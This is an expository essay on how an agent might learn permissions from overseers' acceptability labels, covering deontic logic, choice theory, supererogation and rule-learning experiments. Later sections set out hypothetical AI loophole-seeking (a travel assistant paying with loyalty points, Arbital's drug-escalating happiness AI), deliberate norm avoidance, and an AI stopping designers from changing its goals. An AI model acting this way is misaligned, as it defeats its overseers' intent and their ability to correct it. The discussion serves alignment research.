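$$v_\delta(p) = \delta\, v_{\max}(p) + (1-\delta)\, v_{\min}(p), \qquad 0 < \delta < 1$$

With the good-enough values, the best flight is worth 10 and the worst is worth 2, so flying is worth $2 + 8\delta$, which reaches the threshold of 4 if $\delta$ is at least 0.25. Judging a description only by its worst case gives the "every way" sense of permission, and judging it only by its best case gives the "some way" sense. Intermediate weights describe an overseer who tolerates some bad ways of flying if there are good enough ones. Hansson proves that judging by the best case alone brings back the principle behind the boat example, but does not settle which ranking of descriptions works best.

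### What the best acts guarantee

An agent usually chooses an act without knowing exactly what will follow. The philosopher John Horty showed that this is a problem for theories that base obligations only on the best possible worlds. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone with 5 dollars can keep it or gamble it, and the gamble either wins another 5 dollars or loses everything. Such theories imply that the person ought to gamble, however unlikely they are to win, because the best possible world is one in which they gamble and win.

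Horty's own method has three steps, which Shi summarises:

1. Rank the possible outcomes.
2. Find the optimal acts. An act is optimal if no other act dominates it, meaning that no other act does at least as well whatever happens and better in some cases.
3. The agent ought to bring about whatever all the optimal acts guarantee.

In the gambling example, neither act dominates the other, so the person may do either. The same is true if the travel assistant has to choose between the slow train, worth 5, and the standby ticket, worth 10 if there is a seat and 0 if there isn't. Under Horty's theory, it ought to buy one of the two, but it has no obligation to buy either one in particular.

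If the direct flight is certain to be available, however, it dominates the train, because it is worth 10 whatever happens. The train is then impermissible under Horty's theory, even though the overseer accepts it. His theory therefore extends the tied-for-best standard to acts with uncertain outcomes. A learner should not use it to interpret the labels of an overseer who accepts anything good enough.

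Another way to handle uncertainty is to compare expected values. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a version of Horty's logic in which an act is optimal if it has the highest expected value. Under this rule, the assistant ought to buy the standby ticket if the chance of a seat is 60%, as in the earlier example, but take the train if the chance is 40%.

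### Starting from norms instead

Other logics take norms as basic and don't need a ranking. In input/output logic, a norm pairs a condition with a requirement. The facts of the situation go in, and the requirements whose conditions hold come out. If the norms are "when a colleague requests a trip, book it" and "when a cardholder has not consented, do not charge the card", the assistant may not book D\*, whatever the sale is worth. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) analyses weak and strong permission across this family of logics.

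In these systems, an express permission can override a prohibition, not just confirm that nothing forbids an action. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a traffic law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right when it is safe. The system needs a definition stating that turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise it would not detect the conflict between the two rules.

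Different norms can produce the same acceptability labels, so the labels alone don't show which norms are in force. A safe right turn at a red light would be labeled "acceptable" whether the law made an exception for right turns or had never forbidden them. The difference would matter if a legislator later repealed the exception, because the turn would then be forbidden.

*On the Two Faces of Deontics* connects the two approaches by noting that a ranking often comes from an explicit list of what matters. It quotes St Paul, who thought it good for a man not to touch a woman, but "better to marry than to burn". That gives three levels: what is best, what is best for those who fall short of it, and what is worst. For the travel assistant, an overseer could list "do not misuse a card" first and "book the trip" second. A, B and C satisfy both priorities, E (booking nothing) satisfies only the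 first, and D (using the card) satisfies only the second, so E ranks above D. Swapping the priorities puts D above E without changing any of the five labels. A learner that knew the order of the priorities could therefore choose between D and E when every acceptable option has sold out.

### Building and learning permissions in agents

Researchers have begun to put these logics into learning agents. Neufeld attached a theorem prover to an agent playing a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earned points but broke a norm. The prover used the written norms to determine whether each action was forbidden, and the agent received a punishment if it was. In effect, the prover supplied acceptability labels during training. In an earlier version of the system, the prover filtered out forbidden actions, and if no action complied, a "lesser evil" module scored each one by how much of the normative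 system it violated. Hatschka and colleagues also filter Pac-Man's actions, using norms with different priorities, so their system can rank violations too.

Makarova and Abbas represent an agent's mission as an ordinary reward and its obligations separately, as formulas such as "with probability at least 0.5, eventually reach the goal and avoid the pit". Their algorithm improves the policy step by step, considering only policies that satisfy the formula. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, where no further step of this kind helps, although a very different policy might be better. The algorithm doesn't learn the obligation, so the designer has to write the formula.

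Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, learns which situations are acceptable in the first place. The method gives each possible next situation $w$ a degree of permission $A(w)$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out some smoothing that makes training easier, the degrees to which $p$ is obligatory and permitted are

$$O p = \min_w \min\big(1,\; 1 - A(w) + p(w)\big), \qquad P p = \max_w \max\big(0,\; A(w) + p(w) - 1\big)$$

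where $p(w)$ is 1 if $p$ is true in $w$ and 0 if it is false. If every $A(w)$ is 0 or 1, these are the definitions of standard deontic logic.

In Sulc's example, a car is waiting at a red light. The starting values of $A$ are 1 for waiting longer, 0.9 for driving off after the light turns green, and 0.6 for driving through on red. The rule "if the light is red, do not move" is false only in the last case, so it holds to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Training treats the shortfall of 0.6 as an error and lowers the permission for driving through on red. Moving remains permitted to degree 0.9 throughout, because driving off on green is still allowed.

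That figure is for the "some way" sense of permission. In the "every way" sense, moving would be permitted only to degree 0.6 at first, and not at all once the car learned that it must not drive through on red. An agent that treated the 0.9 as general permission to move would make the same mistake as an assistant that booked D because flying is permitted.

Sulc's system learns permissions from examples of compliant driving and one written rule, without labels on individual moves. Acceptability labels would give the values of $A$ directly for the situations they cover. Sulc describes the case studies as illustrations and acknowledges that simpler methods do as well or better on most of them. Its advantage is that people can inspect the learned permissions one by one and use them to answer questions the system was not trained on.

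In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) tries to recover the reasons behind verdicts. Advisers representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and their conclusion guides the agent. Because writing all the arguments by hand would be laborious, an algorithm extracts them from data on past decisions. It looks for facts that cancel a norm and further facts that restore it. The travel assistant lacks such reasons when it sees only that D is unacceptable.

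When a norm has exceptions, an agent can misbehave without breaking it by bringing about a situation in which the norm no longer applies. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Suppose the travel assistant must get a cardholder's consent before charging their card, unless the cardholder is unreachable and the booking is urgent. The assistant could wait until the cardholder boards a plane and the last seats are about to sell out, and then charge the card. An overseer who saw only the final step might label the charge acceptable, while one who saw the whole trajectory could reject it because the assistant delayed deliberately.

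## Does an action's acceptability depend on the alternatives?

Suppose a fast train starts running on the same route as the slow one (C), at the same price. Although the slow train hasn't changed, an overseer who used to accept it may now reject it because it wastes the colleague's day for no benefit. The overseer may still accept the flight with a stop (B), which has advantages that neither train offers.

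Economists describe verdicts like these with a choice function $f$, which takes a menu $S$ and returns $f(S)$, the set of permitted actions on that menu.

### When a ranking can reproduce the verdicts

Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, applies two conditions from the economist Amartya Sen to permissible acts:

- **Property alpha:** a permitted action stays permitted when other options leave the menu.
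- **Property beta:** if two actions are both permitted on a menu, adding options cannot make only one of them wrong.

In symbols, for any menu $S$ and any smaller menu $T$ drawn from it:

$$\alpha:\; x \in T,\; x \in f(S) \;\Rightarrow\; x \in f(T) \qquad\quad \beta:\; x, y \in f(T),\; x \in f(S) \;\Rightarrow\; y \in f(S)$$

The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give the theorem that makes these conditions important. If the set of actions is finite and every menu has at least one permitted action, then the choice function satisfies alpha and beta if and only if there is a single complete ranking, with ties allowed, that puts exactly the permitted actions at the top of every menu.

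For one direction, removing other options leaves the top option on top, so alpha holds. Options that share the top place are tied, so anything that beats one beats the other, and beta holds too. The train verdicts satisfy alpha but violate beta, because adding the fast train makes the slow train wrong and leaves the flight permitted.

### One child or two

The philosopher Joe Horton published a more serious case of this kind in 2017. As *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) describes it, two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. But if you could not save both, saving one would be permissible and even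 heroic.

| Menu | Permitted |
|---|---|
| do nothing, save one | both |
| do nothing, save two | both |
| save one, save two | save two |
| do nothing, save one, save two | do nothing, save two |

Alpha holds because each action permitted on the full menu stays permitted on any smaller menu that includes it. Beta fails because adding the option of saving two makes saving one wrong but leaves doing nothing permitted. A ranking would have to put doing nothing level with both saving one and saving two, so those two would be level with each other. But in the third row of the table, saving two is permitted and saving one is not.

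A fixed threshold of value, as in the good-enough standard, does no better. It gives an action the same label on every menu, so it cannot permit saving one child on the first menu and forbid it on the last. Letting the threshold vary with the menu doesn't help either. Muñoz points out that saving one child is better than saving none, so any threshold that permits doing nothing also permits saving one.

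A moving threshold still fails if saving one person scores below doing nothing, because a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm requires the opposite order. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you could save one person at great sacrifice to yourself. You may keep the promise or save the person, but you may not skip lunch to sit around. Since saving one is permitted here and doing nothing is wrong, saving one must score higher than doing nothing, whereas in Horton's case it must score lower. No single score can fit both sets of verdicts, however freely the threshold varies between menus.

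### Reasons that require and reasons that justify

Saving both children is supererogatory, meaning it goes beyond the call of duty. Muñoz defines a supererogatory act as one that is optional but better than some other permissible option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting puzzle of why such acts are optional if they are morally good.

A common answer is that two different things determine whether an act is permissible. Joshua Gert distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it. Douglas Portmore's version separates moral reasons, which can create obligations, from non-moral ones, which can excuse people from them. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and conditional obligation*, likewise trace supererogation to a clash between requiring and justifying reasons. Muñoz's own preferred account has only one kind of reason but adds prerogatives,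 which can justify an act without counting in its favour. Let $r(x)$ be the weight of the reasons for $x$ and $p(x)$ the weight of the prerogative to do it. An act $x$ is permitted if, for every alternative $y$,

$$r(y) \le r(x) + p(x)$$

Muñoz gives these illustrative weights for the rescue:

| | Do nothing | Save one | Save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogative | 10 | 0 | 0 |

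Doing nothing has a total of 11, which exceeds the 10 in favour of saving two, so it is permitted. Saving one has a total of 5, so it is wrong when saving two is possible. If saving two is not possible, the strongest competing reason is the 1 for doing nothing, so saving one is permitted. A wrong act can therefore be better than a permissible one, since there is more reason to save one child than to save none.

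Kamm's case requires a refinement, because the promise could rule out doing nothing only if its reasons weighed more than 11, and they would then rule out both rescues as well. Muñoz solves this by making prerogatives comparative. You have a prerogative to do nothing rather than lose your arms, but none to do nothing rather than go to lunch, because lunch does you no harm. The theory gives all the right verdicts if the reasons for keeping the promise weigh 3 and every act that spares your arms has a prerogative of 10 against the rescues and 0 otherwise.

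Two "acceptable" labels therefore leave out most of what matters about the rescue, and even labels for the actions on every menu would not reveal it. Suppose the reasons for doing nothing weighed 5 and the prerogative 6. There would then be as much reason to do nothing as to save one, but every verdict in the rescue table would be the same. An agent trained to pick any acceptable action could do nothing every time.

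The labels also depend on who would have to make the sacrifice. Pummer suggests that if you could save the children without sacrificing anything, you ought to save both. So if an overseer labels it acceptable for a person to refuse a rescue that would take their arms, that label should not be read as permission for a robot to refuse the same rescue when it could carry it out unharmed.

### Options that no ranking compares

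A second reply is to keep a ranking but allow some pairs of options to be incomparable. An action is permitted if no available action is better. In the rescue case, saving two is better than saving one, but doing nothing is not better than, worse than, or exactly as good as either rescue. This ranking gives the right verdict on all four menus. It also fits Kamm's case if keeping the promise is better than doing nothing and cannot be compared with the rescues.

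Muñoz illustrates such gaps with tea and coffee. You may think neither is better, and still think so after somebody improves the coffee slightly. If the two had been exactly equal, the improvement should have made the coffee better than the tea.

Anyone who accepts this reply cannot say that saving one child is better than saving none, which is one reason Muñoz prefers prerogatives. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, also objects to incomplete rankings because we cannot always tell from the verdicts whether two options are equally good or impossible to compare. If the two options stand in the same relation to every other option, the verdicts on every menu are the same either way. The verdicts do rule out equality between doing nothing and saving one, because the option of saving two makes saving one unacceptable but leaves doing nothing acceptable.

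### Which moral theories are rankings in disguise?

Some philosophers think that almost any moral theory can be rewritten as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this consequentializing, which means constructing a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts as a rival theory. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise ranks as a bad outcome. If the prohibition is absolute, no other benefit can make up for a broken promise.

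Brown asks which theories cannot be rewritten in this way. He represents a theory by the outcomes it permits each agent to choose from each finite menu. He then proves that these verdicts are the top of exactly one complete ranking if and only if three conditions hold:

- **Agent neutrality:** the permitted outcomes do not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every menu contains at least one permitted outcome.
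- **Dominance:** if $x$ is permitted and $y$ is wrong on one menu, $y$ is wrong on every menu that contains $x$.

The proof ranks $y$ at least as good as $x$ if $y$ is permitted when those are the only two options. The hard part is to show that this ranking is transitive. Suppose $y$ is at least as good as $x$, and $z$ at least as good as $y$, but $z$ is not at least as good as $x$. Then $z$ is wrong when $x$ is the only alternative, so by dominance it is wrong on the menu of all three. If $y$ were permitted there, dominance would make $z$ wrong against $y$ alone, but $z$ is permitted in that pair. So $y$ is wrong too, and the same argument then shows that $x$ is wrong. Nothing on the menu is permitted, which contradicts the second condition.

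Each condition excludes some familiar views. Agent neutrality fails if people must not violate rights themselves, even to prevent more violations by others. For example, an overseer might forbid each of two travel assistants to misuse one card, even if doing so would stop the other from misusing two. No single ranking could reproduce these labels, though a separate ranking for each assistant could. The second condition fails if the overseer rejects every option, as may happen when only D and E are left.

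Dominance fails in the rescue case. On the full menu, doing nothing is permitted and saving one is wrong, so dominance implies that saving one is wrong whenever doing nothing is possible. But saving one is permitted when those are the only two options.

Brown shows that some theories which use numerical values also fail dominance. One permits any outcome with at least 80% of the well-being of the best available. With outcomes of 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is not. If 60 replaces 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both permitted. Another theory lets people sacrifice their own interests by allowing them to maximise either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except themselves. It also makes an option wrong on one menu and permitted on another that includes the same rival.

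A consequentializer could let the goodness of an outcome vary with the menu of available actions. Brown objects that many different rankings would then fit the verdicts equally well, so there would no longer be one thing that everybody ought to maximise. This approach would also be of little use to a learner, because a reward of 1 for whatever is permitted on the current menu and 0 for everything else would reproduce any set of labels but predict nothing about a new menu.

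Christian Barry and Seth Lazar propose that, in the rescue case, the chance to save two creates a new moral reason against saving one. Muñoz replies that the case does not require anything so drastic, and that the reasons for and against each pair of options can stay the same, since saving two defeats saving one whatever else is available.

### Wrong, but better than nothing

Horton uses a principle that may seem obvious, which is that if A is permissible and an alternative B is wrong, you ought to do A rather than B. In the rescue case, it implies that you ought to save neither child rather than only one. A learner that turns labels into comparisons by ranking everything accepted above everything rejected would also rank saving neither above saving only one.

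Horton avoids this result by making the verdict on doing nothing depend on the agent. Somebody who is willing to lose their arms for one child cannot use that loss as an excuse, so they ought to save both. Doing nothing is permissible only for somebody who is unwilling to save either. Pummer finds it odd that an ungenerous person would be required to do less than a generous person who makes the same choice. If Horton is right, however, a record of all the available options would not be enough to interpret the label, because the overseer's verdict would also depend on what the agent was willing to do.

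Pummer rejects the principle instead. In his example, one button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. If you press either, you die in agony. You may press neither, but it seems wrong to press the first when you could press the second. The principle then implies that if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer thinks you instead have a conditional permission to do the next best thing if you are not going to do the best. That seems more plausible, and it implies that converting labels into comparisons is unsafe whenever the overseer allows people to avoid a sacrifice.

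### Labels that have lost their menus

Suppose the fast train runs on 40% of days, and the overseer accepts the slow train only on the other 60%. A dataset that records only the option and the verdict will contain both "slow train, acceptable" and "slow train, unacceptable", and both labels are correct. As in the voucher task, a learner that used the noisy threshold model would mistake the overseer's consistent rule for inconsistent judgment. The overseer would reject the slow train every time on a route where the fast one always runs.

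If the dataset includes the menus, a learner can use alpha to tell which labels carry over to other menus. An "acceptable" label still holds on any smaller menu that includes the action, and an "unacceptable" label still holds on any larger one. The reverse inferences are unsafe. For example, if saving one child is labeled acceptable when the alternative is doing nothing, the learner can't infer whether it is still acceptable when saving two is also an option.

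A further condition, gamma, requires that an action permitted on each of several menus stay permitted when the menus are combined. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) credits Sen with showing in 1971 that choices satisfy alpha and gamma exactly when they follow from comparisons between pairs, even if those comparisons do not form a complete ranking. The rescue case satisfies both conditions. When both hold, an action is permitted on a menu exactly when it is permitted in a pair with each alternative. This saves a lot of labelling, because 20 options form over a million menus of two or more but only 190 pairs. The overseer has to label both options in each pair, because picking the better one would not show that doing nothing is allowed.

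Alpha can fail too. If a company forbids staff to buy the most expensive ticket on sale, a direct flight may be acceptable while a business-class seat is available but unacceptable once that seat is gone, because the direct flight is then the most expensive. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) responds with a version of the theory that takes such norms into account. A learner that knew the company's rule could first remove the most expensive ticket and then apply an ordinary ranking to the rest. Without the rule, it might mistake the two verdicts on the direct flight for an error.

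## What should a learner assume about actions nobody has labelled?

Suppose a bus company starts a night service on the colleague's route. The overseer has never labelled the bus, and no known rule excludes it, so it is permitted only in the weak sense. Whether the assistant may book it depends on a closure principle, a default that settles the status of actions without a verdict. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, compare two:

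- **Natural liberty:** whatever is not forbidden is allowed.
- **Residual prohibition:** whatever is not allowed is forbidden.

The assistant may book the bus under natural liberty but not under residual prohibition. It needs one of these defaults. Gaus and Nichols note that somebody who cannot rank two attractive options can pick either, but somebody who wants to obey rules has no way to choose if the rules leave open whether each option is permitted.

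Both principles apply to kinds of action, so the learner also has to decide what counts as a new kind. Every booking is new if descriptions include the date and seat number, but no booking is new if the only description is "travel".

### What people infer from a few rules

Gaus and Nichols taught made-up rules to people recruited online, then asked about actions the rules did not mention. In their first study, with 114 participants, those who had learned prohibitions tended to think that other actions were allowed. The answers of those who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance, and a second study with 49 participants had the same result. In a later study with 93 participants, people who had learned only prohibitions answered very differently from those who had learned only permissions. People who had learned both a permission and a prohibition answered much more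 like the prohibition group, which suggests some bias towards natural liberty, the principle that actions are allowed unless they are prohibited.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found the same pattern across several experiments. Prohibitions led people to infer that anything not forbidden was allowed (natural liberty), and permissions led them to infer that anything not permitted was forbidden (residual prohibition). People were less inclined to assume an action was allowed if it might cause harm.

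In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated one of these experiments and added obligations. Adults read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. The rules allowed, forbade or required mice to visit these barns. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible, how forbidden and how obligatory it was to visit the green barn. Each group had 40 people.

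| Rules taught | Permissible | Forbidden | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| two permissions | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| two prohibitions | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| two obligations | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults also infer natural liberty from obligations. The evidence is weaker here, because the average rating of 4.0 is not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. Individual ratings were spread almost as widely as the scale allows, so people probably disagreed about whether a mouse that had to visit two barns was free to visit a third. Adults did not infer a new obligation from any kind of rule.

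The researchers told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged 4 to 6. Of the children who learned prohibitions, 25 out of 35 said it was okay to enter the green barn. Of those who learned permissions, 23 out of 34 said it was not okay, a result just short of statistical significance. Of those who learned obligations, 23 out of 33 said it was not okay, the opposite of the effect Stegall and colleagues saw in adults. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), the later journal article on this research, covers 115 adults and 120 children. It reports that children who learned prohibitions were restrictive about new actions until age 5, when they began to answer like adults.

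Nichols and Gaus predicted the adults' answers from a theory called pedagogical sampling, which holds that learners assume the teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative things to say. If two barns out of ten are forbidden, a helpful teacher names those two rather than the eight that are allowed. Two prohibitions are therefore evidence that the rest is allowed, and two permissions are evidence that the rest is forbidden. Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants explained their answers this way, including one who wrote of the green barn that "until expressed it is allowed".

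This reasoning works for a rule book but often not for acceptability labels. The mice's book was complete, so leaving out the green barn was informative. In most of the methods described earlier, an algorithm or the agent's own behaviour determines what the overseer sees. The travel assistant's overseer may have said nothing about the night bus only because nobody asked about it.

### How broadly to read a prohibition

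A learner must also decide how far each rule extends. Suppose the assistant learns of three unacceptable bookings, all of them first-class tickets on another person's card. These examples fit a narrow rule that bans unauthorised charges only for first-class flights and trains, but they also fit a broad rule that extends the ban to economy flights and trains, hotels and hire cars.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people settle such questions with the size principle, which also helps to explain how children learn the meanings of words. If each example is equally likely to be any of the cases a rule covers, then the probability of $n$ particular examples under a rule that covers $|R|$ kinds is

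$$P(\text{examples} \mid R) = \left(\frac{1}{|R|}\right)^n$$

The three examples therefore favour the narrow rule by $(6/2)^3 = 27$ to 1, because under the broad rule at least one of them would probably have involved an economy ticket, a hotel or a car.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend picks one die from a set of dice with 6 to 10 sides each, rolls it 12 times and always gets a number below 6. Every die in the set could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to have done so as the ten-sided one.

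A learner that already thinks the broad rule more plausible should combine this belief with the examples. If it initially considers the broad rule 100 times as likely as the narrow one, it should still favour the broad rule by about 4 to 1 after three examples, but favour the narrow rule after five.

The size principle holds only if someone draws the examples from the cases the rule covers. Suppose the assistant had tried to buy only first-class tickets, and the overseer had labelled each attempt. Every attempt would be unacceptable under both rules, so the labels would favour neither, however many there were. Hotels and cars would be missing from the examples because the assistant never tried to book them. A learner that applied the size principle anyway would wrongly become almost certain of the narrow rule. It might then conclude that it could book D\*, the last seat that saves the sale,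 as long as the seat was in economy.

Demonstrations fit the size principle better, because a demonstrator chooses from the actions that are allowed. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm uses similar reasoning when it forbids a rewarding action that nobody took. The principle favours a narrow rule around the examples, so it leaves more actions forbidden when the examples show allowed behaviour and more actions allowed when they show violations.

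### Bans on acts and bans on outcomes

Nichols and colleagues use the size principle to explain why people usually read a rule as a ban on doing something, not as a ban on letting it happen. In May's example, a child who hears adults object to broken promises could infer either a ban on breaking one's own promises or a duty to minimise promise-breaking by everyone. Cases in which a person breaks their own promise are a small subset of the cases in which somebody's promise gets broken, so if all the examples are of the first kind, they favour the narrower rule.

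*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments drew a firm conclusion from one example. After seeing a single violation in which somebody intentionally caused an outcome, they inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone can't justify such a firm conclusion from one example unless the broad rule covers far more cases than the narrow one. In the card example, one rejected booking would favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1.

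Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also learn what rules are usually like, and expect a new rule to be about acts because most rules they have met are. In one study, participants who first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely than those who learned three rules against causing one to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In another, three rules against allowing an outcome had a larger effect than a single rule. In a third, examples of laws against accidentally causing harm made people more likely to read a new rule as covering accidents. The expectation therefore responds to evidence, although these results do not show how people first acquired it.

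May objects that a theory of moral learning must also explain rules with a wide scope. People often wrong each other through omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The label on E gives the travel assistant a rule of this kind, because booking nothing is an omission. A booking site might also have another person's card saved as the default. If the assistant reads the prohibition as a ban on entering somebody else's card number, it may leave the saved card in place and let the site charge it.

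### The default in a classifier

A machine learner without an explicit closure principle still has a default, because a trained classifier gives an answer for every input. Suppose the assistant learns from labelled fares between 100 and 1,000 euros, and fits a model in which the log-odds of acceptance are $(700 - \text{fare})/50$. The model rates a 3-euro ticket to another continent as more than 99.99% likely to be acceptable. The overseer would probably suspect fraud, but the labels include no fares that low, so the model extends the trend.

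A designer can make the default explicit instead. One simple classifier estimates the probability that action $x$ is acceptable as

$$p(x) = \frac{m\,p_0 + \sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{m + \sum_i k(x,x_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the overseer accepted action $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $k(x,x_i)$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. The default is $p_0$, and $m$ is the weight it receives. Setting $p_0 = 1$ gives natural liberty, and $p_0 = 0$ gives residual prohibition.

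With $m = 1$, if ten accepted actions each have a similarity of 0.9 to the new one, the estimate is 1.0 under the permissive default and 0.9 under the restrictive one, so the choice of default hardly matters. If the similarities add up to only 0.1, the estimates are 1.0 and 0.09, and the default determines whether the action is judged acceptable. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. The night bus resembles the slow train, which the overseer accepts, if the measure compares price and arrival time, but it may not if the measure compares the colleague's chances of sleeping.

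Several of the algorithms described earlier also have a default. Anwar and colleagues' training objective pushes their network towards allowing anything there is no reason to forbid. Lindner and colleagues' agent rejects every policy that is not a mixture of demonstrated ones.

### What each default costs

Let $q$ be the probability that an unlabelled action is unacceptable, $h$ the harm if it is, and $b$ the benefit if it isn't. Allowing the action is better on average when

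$$(1-q)\,b > q\,h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If the harm is nine times the benefit, for example, the limit is 10%. Participants in Nichols and Gaus's experiments seem to have adjusted similarly when an action could cause harm. An agent could do the same by using natural liberty for low-stakes choices, such as which bus to book, and residual prohibition for payments.

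Gaus and Nichols argue that societies do better with natural liberty, because open, dynamic societies constantly produce new situations that people need to explore. Residual prohibition rules out every new train service until somebody approves it, which does more harm the faster the world changes. It can also leave an agent with no permitted action. If flights A and B and train C sell out, the assistant may not take the bus or decline to book anything, because neither option has been labelled acceptable. It therefore needs an approved fallback.

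These arguments treat unlabelled actions as if the agent found them by chance. But an agent that searches for the best option is more likely to find the harmful ones. Suppose 1% of unlabelled actions are unacceptable. The benefit of an acceptable action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the benefit of an unacceptable one anything from 0 to 20, because disregarding other people allows larger gains. The agent assumes that everything unlabelled is allowed and takes the most beneficial action it has considered.

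| Unlabelled actions considered | Chance that the chosen action is unacceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | over 99% |

The relevant $q$ is that of the action the agent would choose, not that of a typical unlabelled action. With a limit of 10%, the permissive default is reasonable for an agent that considers ten options but too risky for one that considers a hundred. This result assumes that unacceptable actions can bring larger gains than acceptable ones. If both kinds had the same range of benefits, the chance that the chosen action is unacceptable would stay at 1% however many actions the agent considered.

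### The nearest unblocked strategy

Actions close to a forbidden one are especially likely to bring such gains, since they are likely to share whatever drew the agent to the forbidden action. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, if designers penalise the option $X$ that an agent considers best, its next-best option may be a very similar $X'$ that just escapes the penalty. For example, if the travel assistant may not buy a first-class seat on another person's card, it might buy the same seat with that person's loyalty points.

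Arbital's main example is an AI system whose goal is human happiness. The designers notice that it plans to give people heroin, so they penalise this. It turns to cocaine, and after they penalise all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily. After each penalty the system goes back to harmless behaviour, so the problem appears solved until the system becomes capable enough to think of something new. The plan to pay others also shows why it can be dangerous to read rules only as bans on the agent's own acts.

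Arbital gives three preconditions:

- The agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking one route leads it to others.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to list every similar option. In noughts and crosses they could check that no other square works like the centre, but they can't do this for every chemical that works like heroin.
- The agent does not already have a complete and accurate definition of what is valuable. If it did, it could simply avoid everything of low value.

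A learner trained on acceptability labels may be less vulnerable than this story suggests, because it can generalise. After seeing several drugs labelled "unacceptable", it might learn to avoid drugging people in general, without a separate penalty for each substance. But according to Arbital, human-made examples probably would not cover every relevant dimension of something as complex as human values. A learner that used the size principle on such examples would generalise even less, because it would favour the narrowest ban that fits them.

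In the discussion below the article, one commenter agrees that a system built to maximise a goal minus a list of exclusions would fail, but expects sensible designers to build something else for that reason. The reply is that other designs may turn into similar searches, including agents that choose whatever their overseer would approve of. Learned acceptability carries the same risk, because an agent that maximises a classifier's output will tend to find the actions that the classifier wrongly accepts.

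The evidence for the worry comes mostly from cases outside machine learning. Arbital points out that when a law blocks a profitable practice, people very often switch to a similar one that barely complies. Gaus and Nichols describe a 1981 cricket match in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain told the bowler to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible to hit a six. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but it caused an outcry that eventually involved the Australian prime minister.

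Eurisko, an early computer program written by Douglas Lenat, did something similar. It designed fleets for a war game and found an unexpectedly powerful use for the ships that carried fuel. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing down the fleet. These cases show that people and programs exploit the gaps next to a new rule, but not how often an agent trained on acceptability labels would do so.

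### Changing the norms as the world changes

Another reply to the worry is that norms can change. Human societies also face people who look for loopholes, and they respond with new rules and judgements. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI systems should adapt to the changing norms of human groups, and that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. Her ICML conference abstract of the same title describes how societies use formal and informal institutions to reach shared classifications of what is acceptable, and align people's behaviour with them. On this view, a set of acceptability labels records the norms at one point in time, and a learner should expect further verdicts.

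Ayars and Nichols's experiments provide a little support, since a few examples were enough to change how broadly people read the next rule. An agent that learned the same way might respond to a label on the loyalty points by reading its other prohibitions more broadly. But the participants were people learning simple rules in a short study, and they had nothing to gain from reading them narrowly.

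Updating also has to keep pace with the agent. If the assistant makes 100 bookings a day and the overseer takes three days to notice a new loophole, the assistant may use it 300 times before the norm changes. That may be tolerable for loyalty points, which the assistant can refund, but not for irreversible harm. In Arbital's story, updating eventually stops working because the system becomes capable enough to stop its designers from changing its goals.

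The default determines who is worse off when an update is slow. If the assistant may do anything nobody has forbidden, a delay gives it more time to spend other people's points. An assistant that needs approval first would instead make the colleague wait until the overseer approves the night bus.

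## What happens when language models are trained on acceptable-or-not labels?

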